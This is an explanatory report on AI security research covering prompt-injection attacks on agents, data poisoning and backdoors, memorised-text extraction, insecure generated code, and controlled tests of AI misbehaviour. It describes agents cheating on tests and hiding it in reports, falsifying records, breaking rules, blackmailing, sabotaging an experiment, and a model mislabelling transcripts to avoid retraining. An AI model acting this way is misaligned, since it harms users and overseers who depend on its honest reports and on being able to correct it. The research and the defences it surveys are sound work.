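The formula overstates the risk in every row, most of all over long runs, presumably because the model keeps resisting in some scenarios however often the attacker tries. The tests differ, so the rows don't show steady progress. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent in the competition and 4.7 per cent here, where all the attacks were strong. The setting matters as much. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded, but when the model operated a computer through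 its screen, 57.1 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with added safeguards.

On the benchmark in the last two rows, attackers hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20 per cent of the time, and the best model from any company other than Anthropic 16.5 per cent of the time. Opus 5 is clearly much harder to hijack. But an attacker can send one message to many people. If an email worked 0.2 per cent of the time and reached 10,000 assistants, about 20 would obey it.

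Anthropic also found no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would still get through 129 independent scenarios without a failure about 7 per cent of the time. The result also applies only to the attacks that Anthropic used.

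By November 2026 some models gave way to fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's competitions. That month Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much a stronger attacker could change such results. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), 16 agents worked together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and copying from one another's best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon hijacked another copy of the same model in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 per cent within 320. They succeeded in 99 per cent of scenarios against three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

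Attacking agents powered by weaker Gemini models never hijacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. A good score can therefore become outdated even if the tested model doesn't change, because attackers can start using a better model.

Kurakin and colleagues tested harmless goals, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutor to also record a blood pressure reading. A model might do this and still refuse to steal files, so the success rate for serious crimes is probably below 34 per cent. They argue that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful act, but they did not test this. They also switched off Google's outside defences in the main tests. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacking model hijacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

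Other recent results are mixed. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average and made the agents worse at their proper tasks. No model openly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs, so a refusal would seldom have alerted the user. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the same document, despite its reassuring headline, also records Mythos 5 becoming less effective at blocking injections. Both can be true, since a model may improve on one test and get worse on another.

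### A coding agent that ran a stranger's program

Researchers have also hijacked products that people use every day. In July 2026, a researcher who writes as veganmosfet asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the Fable 5 model, to summarise a code repository that contained only a simple description file. The agent eventually ran an untrusted program without asking the user, although the task didn't require it to run anything (veganmosfet, 2026, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*). An attacker who can run a program on someone's computer can usually steal or destroy whatever that person has access to.

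In two of ten runs of the attack, the agent inspected the program carefully and refused to run it. In four runs, the attack set off Anthropic's safety classifiers. The older Opus 4.8 ran the program more reliably. The demonstration had no victims, and ten runs are too few to give a precise rate, but it confirms that this kind of attack can work on a complete product with its filters on.

Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, including one in which Microsoft's Copilot leaked personal information. Gray Swan has since started a three-week bounty for injections against agents in the software that customers use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its results should reflect the security of real products better than tests on simulated mailboxes do.

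### Training the model to resist

One way to defend an agent is to train its model to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's first, then the user's, and text from web pages and files last. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. The attacking model may alter one search result or a few minor files, and can test its text on the defending model. It earns a reward when an attack works. The defending model earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, since it could otherwise learn to ignore all outside text. As each model improves, the other has to find better methods.

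GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and hijacked an AI-powered vending machine. It also found more attacks than human competitors had in Gray Swan's scenarios. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into a chat better than those that came through tools and outside content.

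Training a model to resist prompt injection has little effect on its usefulness. Google DeepMind (2025) found that it made Gemini harder to hijack without significantly affecting normal work. The main expense is computing power, and OpenAI calls its own training run the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Training lowers the success rate of attacks that developers have tried and of similar ones, but it cannot guarantee protection because nobody can check every possible text in advance.

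### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and to restrict what it can do when that happens. Ordinary software outside the model checks each command against fixed rules and applies them regardless of what an email says. David C recommends that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger cannot search a company's shared folders, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to search them either.

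This rule would have stopped the injected salary leak described earlier, but it would also stop much useful work. If an accountant outside the company emails to ask for last month's invoice, the assistant can no longer read the request, find the invoice and send it. The company can restore the service by having a person approve each file, which takes time. Or it can write narrower rules, such as allowing the assistant to send invoices to the accountant's address and nothing else. Someone then has to anticipate each legitimate task, which gets harder as the agent's work becomes more varied.

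Some designs keep more of the agent's usefulness by separating planning from reading. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one model writes the plan from the user's request before any outside text is read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an address. An injected instruction can falsify the date but cannot add a step to the plan. This design suits tasks that the user can specify in advance. It works much less well for open-ended requests, such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the right steps depend on what the messages contain.

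Such a design can give a guarantee, but only for the actions its rules cover, and only if the software enforces those rules correctly on every route. If an agent has no means of sending files outside the company, an attacker cannot trick it into leaking them that way. The guarantee does not cover harm that an agent can do with the permissions its task requires. The assistant that hid the contract deadline used only its permission to mark messages as read, which it needed to sort mail. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for a screening model to approve it. The attack succeeds if the model returns a false score, even if it has no tools.

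Most experts recommend both approaches, because each covers some of what the other misses. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on training alone, and Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next. According to a NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026), organisations have begun to use both instruction ranking and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its job requires. The right balance depends on the agent. For one that can move money or delete records, strict limits are worth a considerable loss of convenience, because even Opus 5's failure rate would be too high for irreversible actions. An agent that only summarises public web pages has little access to take away, so its safety depends mainly on how well the model resists injected instructions.

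Operators can also watch for attacks in progress. An attacker usually has to refine the injected text over several attempts, and David C advises logging failed commands, which may reveal the early attempts before one succeeds.

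## Poisoned training data, leaked data and insecure code

A model that refuses every harmful request can still have hidden behaviour planted by an attacker, recite private text from its training data, or write code that attackers can exploit. Tests of refusals don't reveal these weaknesses, so researchers have had to measure them in other ways.

### How a model learns a trigger

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The result is often a backdoor, with a trigger such as an odd phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two probability distributions for its output y, depending on whether the input x contains the trigger T:

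p(y | x) = p_attack(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not

Ordinary training can produce a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase. Suppose a few hundred training documents contain a strange phrase followed by gibberish. Each time the model trains on one of them, its weights are adjusted to make gibberish more likely after the phrase. No other document contains the phrase, so the rest of the data does little to correct the association. The model still learns to predict normal text everywhere else, and it behaves normally until someone types the phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it by accident.

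Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some genuine text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

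The effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few for a model of any size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion used to train the smallest. If the attacker had needed to poison the same share of the largest model's data as of the smallest's, the attack would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

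The backdoor in this experiment was harmless because it only made the model produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to install backdoors that bypass safety rules or write flawed code, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where a trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A real attacker must also get the documents into a developer's training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. But an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could add more text by making that page longer.

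Better evidence about harmful backdoors comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey a harmful request only when a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that steal a user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. The agent does the requested work and issues one extra command, but mentions only the requested work in its reply. Across 161 training runs on a small model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where these made up almost half of the data. So the absolute number mattered more than the share here too, but the figure of 250 does not hold for all backdoors. When poisoned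 examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models sometimes tried to steal credentials without the trigger, which makes them easier to detect.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, relies on backdoored models often memorising the poisoned examples unusually well. When the scanner gives a model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, the model outputs fragments of its training data. The scanner collects phrases that recur in these fragments and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's answers less varied and very different from its usual ones, and also changes how the model weighs the parts of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

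The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt named a certain year. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small: a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 about 5 per cent of the time. The scanner also needs access to the weights, and an attacker who knew about it could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

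Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's method on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak traces of memorised poisoned data. They instead train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but is never trained on the trigger, so the two models diverge sharply on prompts that contain it, and somewhat on prompts about similar subjects. An auditor can then read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a theme. This method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight of the backdoors they tested. However, they had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method might reveal nothing if an auditor's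 collection lacked such prompts.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. No method found every backdoor. Automated searches for text that produced the bad behaviour kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. Testing about 24,000 candidate triggers one at a time worked wherever the backdoor itself worked, but the list already included the right trigger. A defender could therefore recognise a trigger by testing it, but finding an unknown phrase is much harder, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible pairs and far more combinations of three or more.

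Since nobody can reliably find a backdoor after training, many people want better control of training data. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, uses the 250-document result to argue for provenance records, which show where each piece of training data came from. Natanzi and Tang add limits on who can change a dataset, digital signatures on approved versions and scans for poisoned entries. Provenance records alone would not pick out 250 poisoned pages among billions of good ones, but a developer who found one poisoned page could use the records to trace others from the same source and identify the models trained on them.

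### What models memorise and recite

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Researchers commonly take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

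Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models could repeat passages of their training data word for word. In 2023 researchers extracted training text from ChatGPT with a simple, repetitive prompt. Developers have since trained their models to refuse such requests and added filters that block long quotations.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these protections on four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking for more. For two of the models, they first had to use a jailbreak that tries random variations of the request until one works. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel, counting only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

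| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book extracted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of their risk. The table also shows an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones an earlier study had found heavily memorised, and most runs recovered 10 per cent or less. All four models are now old, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day notice to the companies ended in December 2025.

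A model that refuses to reproduce text it has memorised may still be able to do so. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might well choose. When given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced passages from those books word for word, some longer than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

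Their headline claim, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, is much weaker. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure includes any match of five words or more. The models wrote 100 answers for every excerpt, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so many short phrases would match by chance. The summaries may also have contained some of the wording. Cooper, who also worked on the commercial extraction study, accepts that the long passages are genuine.

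Liu and colleagues' own figures support much of this criticism. In the tests across different authors, matches covered 48.5 per cent of a book on average, but only 5.6 per cent of the covered words were in passages of 50 words or more. Long passages therefore made up roughly 3 per cent of the average book. Some books were far above this average, such as *Coraline*, of which GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent in long passages. Chance and leaked wording probably don't explain all the shorter matches either, because the original GPT-4o, given the same kind of summaries, matched only 7.4 per cent on average.

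Books are convenient for these tests because researchers can compare the output with a published text. The same process can expose personal records or passwords in training data, although researchers can infer little about a record that appeared once from high rates for a famous novel. Natanzi and Tang recommend removing duplicates and personal information before training, and limiting access to sensitive datasets. They also suggest "canary" tests, in which a developer plants unique strings in the data and later checks whether the model can recite them. Output filters also help, and blocked some of Gemini's recitations in Liu and colleagues' tests. As with jailbreaks, however, they don't stop someone who has the model's weights. Documents that an assistant looks up while it works need ordinary access permissions, because none of these measures protects them.

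Memorisation can also make a model seem better at programming than it is. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that leading models reproduced its solutions almost word for word.

### Programs that work but are insecure

A model can write insecure code even when nobody has attacked it and the request is harmless. For example, someone might ask for a web page that shows customers their orders and get one that works but also lets any visitor read other customers' orders. A user who only checks whether the page works will not notice the flaw.

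Researchers need to test whether a model's code works as well as whether it is secure, because a program that does nothing has no security holes, and a security score alone can make a weak model look better than it is. To test security, some researchers use software that scans code for known mistakes. These scanners can flag harmless code and miss errors in a program's logic. Other researchers attack the running program. A successful attack proves that there is a flaw, but the program may still be unsafe if the attack fails.

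In an early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot 89 programming scenarios that could easily lead to well-known security mistakes. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models write code that is both working and secure, using 392 tasks that ask for the server side of a web application. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program in about 60 per cent of the tasks. Across the models, attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs.

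Agents that edit existing software have done worse on some tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 open-source feature requests that human programmers had once implemented with a security flaw. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 per cent of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5 per cent, so about 83 per cent of its working solutions were insecure. The failure rate for everyday programming is probably much lower, because people had already got these tasks wrong.

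Newer models write working code more often, but the security of that code has improved less. The security company Veracode reported in 2025 that more than 100 models, tested on 80 tasks, introduced a known type of flaw in 45 per cent of cases, and that newer and larger models did little better than older ones. All these studies predate the leading models of late 2026, so the failure rates they report may well be out of date.

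The findings support treating generated code like code from an unknown programmer. An organisation can scan it automatically before accepting it, attack a test copy of the program, and have a person review the parts that handle passwords, payments or permissions. Scanning is the cheapest check and the easiest to require, but it would often miss a flaw like the one in the orders page, where each line may be correct but the program never checks who is making the request.

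### Files, packages and tools that users trust

Many organisations download models that someone else has trained. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes between tampering with a model's code and tampering with its weights. An attacker can hide a malicious program in a model file that runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners can look for such programs, but they do not help against a backdoor in the weights.

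The software around a model has similar weak points. Natanzi and Tang include among them vulnerable packages (ready-made code that developers install) and tampered adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour). An agent also reads a description of each tool it can use, and whoever controls that description can put instructions in it. This works much like prompt injection but can affect every task for which the agent loads the tool.

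Natanzi and Tang recommend scanning packages for known flaws, loading models in a sandbox and keeping a "bill of materials", a list of every component in a system. When someone discovers a bad package, the list shows which systems contain it. They also recommend digital signatures, which let a user check that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. But in the attack that Pallakonda and colleagues studied, the publisher is the attacker, so the signature would be valid. Test scores would not have revealed the attack either, because the poisoned versions of the team's larger model matched the original's average across 18 standard benchmarks.

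Pallakonda and colleagues propose checking an agent's commands before they run. A small classifier screens every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which assesses whether the user's request justifies them. In their test, the monitor caught every attempt to steal credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands. But the attempts all used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other kinds of theft.

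## Misbehaviour without an attacker in controlled tests

Models can also break rules when nobody has poisoned their training data or sent them a malicious email. Agents trained in the ordinary way have cheated on tests, falsified records and, in a staged scenario, resorted to blackmail. Researchers study this behaviour in controlled tests so that they know exactly what the model read and can rule out an attacker.

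### How rewarding results goes wrong

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. But the score only approximates what the developer wants. A coding agent rewarded for passing automated tests can earn the same reward by writing a correct program, writing one that just returns the answers the tests expect, or altering the tests.

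*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects examples of reward hacking. The review comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. In 2026, some versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins because OpenAI's scoring for a "nerdy" personality had happened to favour answers that mentioned them.

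Hard tasks make the problem worse. Suppose honest work passes with probability h and a shortcut gets past the scoring software with probability c. The shortcut earns more reward on average whenever c is greater than h. If c is 0.3, honest work earns three times as much as the shortcut on a task where h is 0.9, but the shortcut earns six times as much where h is 0.05. On an impossible task h is zero, so any reward must come from cheating. Training on broken or impossible tasks can therefore teach a model to keep looking for shortcuts.

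Penalties can teach concealment in the same way, because they lower the score only when someone notices the cheating. Rogero cites research in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked clean, and some models kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In another experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over people's instructions during training.

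### Ability and tendency

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has several options and nobody has asked for the bad one. A model that can write malware may never do so unasked, while a much weaker model may often try to cheat and fail.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, found that models which cheated on its programming tasks could identify this as against users' wishes, and disavowed cheating when asked. Rogero reproduces METR's results for one task under different instructions. The model cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, 80 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when the model was asked to use methods the designer probably intended. Clear instructions therefore did not solve the problem. The differences between the rates may be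 chance, because all are multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 runs per wording.

A tendency to cheat can also make a model's ability hard to measure. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the number of hours a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

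### Cheating on difficult tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a wider investigation of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign newsletter, describes some of the 44 incidents METR documented. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web application as evidence that it had finished the job. Another saw the correct answer by accident and widened its stated margin of error so that its own answer would not look suspiciously precise.

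The 16 per cent is a share of successes, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust finished work. It does not by itself show that agents cheat more often on harder tasks, because the share also rises when honest successes become rarer. If an agent cheated successfully in 5 per cent of all runs, cheating would account for about 5 per cent of successes on tasks it solved honestly 90 per cent of the time, and about 17 per cent on tasks it solved honestly 25 per cent of the time.

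The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in its hacking tests, which ask a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action as cheating, whether or not it works. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in some runs. Each model had 475 runs, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026).

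AISI used another model to search the transcripts and treats the results as lower bounds, because that model misses some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, which AISI attributes to differences in training. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's systems.

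AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often presented it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. An operator who relies on an agent's own account would therefore miss many cases.

### Workplace targets against rules

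Ordinary instructions can produce the same conflict between results and rules. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 simulated jobs, each in two versions. In one version the agent was told to make sure it reached a target, and in the other it was told only that much depended on the result. A panel of models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken an ethical, legal or safety rule.

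In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were "data entry errors" and overwrote them so that everyone qualified.

Across roughly 80 runs per model, the violation rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25 per cent. Li and colleagues also tested older versions of nine models, five of which appear below.

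| Model family | Older version (%) | Newer version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT, 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Gemini Pro, 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6 | 43.8 |
| Kimi K2, 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly too large to be due to chance, but these two are enough to show that customers cannot assume a newer model will follow rules better.

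How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the task. In two nearly identical tasks, agents checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold. They falsified results in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal. The rate from a single test of this kind is therefore not a reliable guide to how a model will behave at work in general.

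Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, studied what agents do when they cannot finish a job without breaking a rule. They tested 12 open-weight models on 97 office scenarios, for a total of 13,968 runs. In one scenario, a research payment needed two signatures but had only one. Everyone who could approve an exception was away, so the right course was to do what the rules allowed, then stop and report back.

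When the rule appeared only in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 43.6 per cent when the agent software told them to keep going until the work was complete and sent up to six reminders if they stopped. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rates were 4.7 per cent without this pressure and 8.5 per cent with it. With the rule only in a document and the pressure applied, rates for individual models ranged from 1 per cent for GLM 5.3 to almost 90 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

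In 98.3 per cent of the document-rule violations under pressure, the agent had the text of the rule in its input before it first used a work tool. Many agents then left the violation out of their reports or misdescribed it. One agent published a status update without the required approval, notified thousands of subscribers, and reported that the update was still a draft.

A company could reduce these violations with little effort by repeating important rules in the task itself, though making the payment software refuse unsigned payments would be safer. Lee and colleagues tested no closed models, so the rates they found may not hold for the products most companies buy.

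### From a narrow habit to broad misconduct

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven. Unlike a backdoor, this wider effect can occur without anyone intending it. A company might cause it by fine-tuning a model on careless financial advice.

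In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, mostly very large ones, and suggests that smaller models do not reliably develop it. The Llama result doesn't fit that suggestion well, so the training data and the scoring method probably matter as much as size. In most of the affected cases in the second paper, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided the problem and kept more than 90 per cent of the gain on the intended task.

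One explanation is that a model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, and narrow training strengthens an unpleasant one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this idea by removing one pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding the pattern to a model without this fine-tuning produced such answers. This is good evidence that the pattern is a cause of misalignment in that model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the general explanation as still contested. It also notes that misalignment scores change substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and that some remedies only hide the problem until a particular context brings it back.

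Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. Rogero summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from complex tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, perhaps because they then had no reason to connect cheating with disobedience. Rogero says this method has known gaps and nobody understands well why it works.

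### Blackmail and its retests

The best-known tests of misbehaviour come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers (Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email read that it would soon be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. According to Dataconomy (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

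Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The full technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces most of the original problem to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The researchers found no sign that rewards had taught the model to blackmail. When its safety training did not cover a situation, the model seems to have treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do.

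They also found that a model can score low for misconduct on the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct across three staged tests from 22 to 15 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the examples also explained the ethical reasons. But this training did not improve the model's behaviour in a broader set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Training generalised better when the model in the examples only advised a user about an ethical dilemma.

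In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tried new scenarios on newer models, with 20 runs each. In one scenario, managers at a fictional AI laboratory had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Kimi K2.6 made a secret change once, and the other ten models never did. Several models often stopped or altered the work without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs.

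In another scenario, a company founder asked an agent for help that amounted to covering up fraud. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The tampering is mostly misuse, since the founder wanted the records changed. But in some runs, GPT-5.5 sent the founder's private information to others to expose the fraud. That is misbehaviour even if exposing fraud looks admirable, because the agent could have been wrong about the fraud and could not take the messages back.

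### Are the tests too artificial?

According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's researchers said that in the 2025 scenarios they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real work usually offers better alternatives. METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations in its risk assessment. It knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

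Lynch and colleagues reply that their cases are early warnings that show developers what to look for before agents get more authority. They searched for failures on purpose and refined the scenarios against particular models, so they advise against using the rates to rank models. This is a fair defence of the research, but it means a 96 per cent blackmail rate is almost no guide to how often an office assistant will blackmail someone. The objection is much weaker against METR's and AISI's results on cheating, because those tests were designed to measure ability, not to tempt the models.

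Critics also suspect that the wording of a prompt pushes models towards the bad option. Lynch and colleagues tested this by changing one part of a prompt and keeping the rest the same. A model had to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. In all 18 transcripts the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so "non-compliant" was always correct. When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of 90 attempts. When the prompt said they would use transcripts with the opposite label for this, the error rate fell to 3.3 per cent.

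The stated consequence must therefore have caused most of the errors. Some Claude models still gave wrong labels when they had an explicit option to decline, so the forced choice does not explain all of the errors. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, and transcripts on another subject might have affected other models more.

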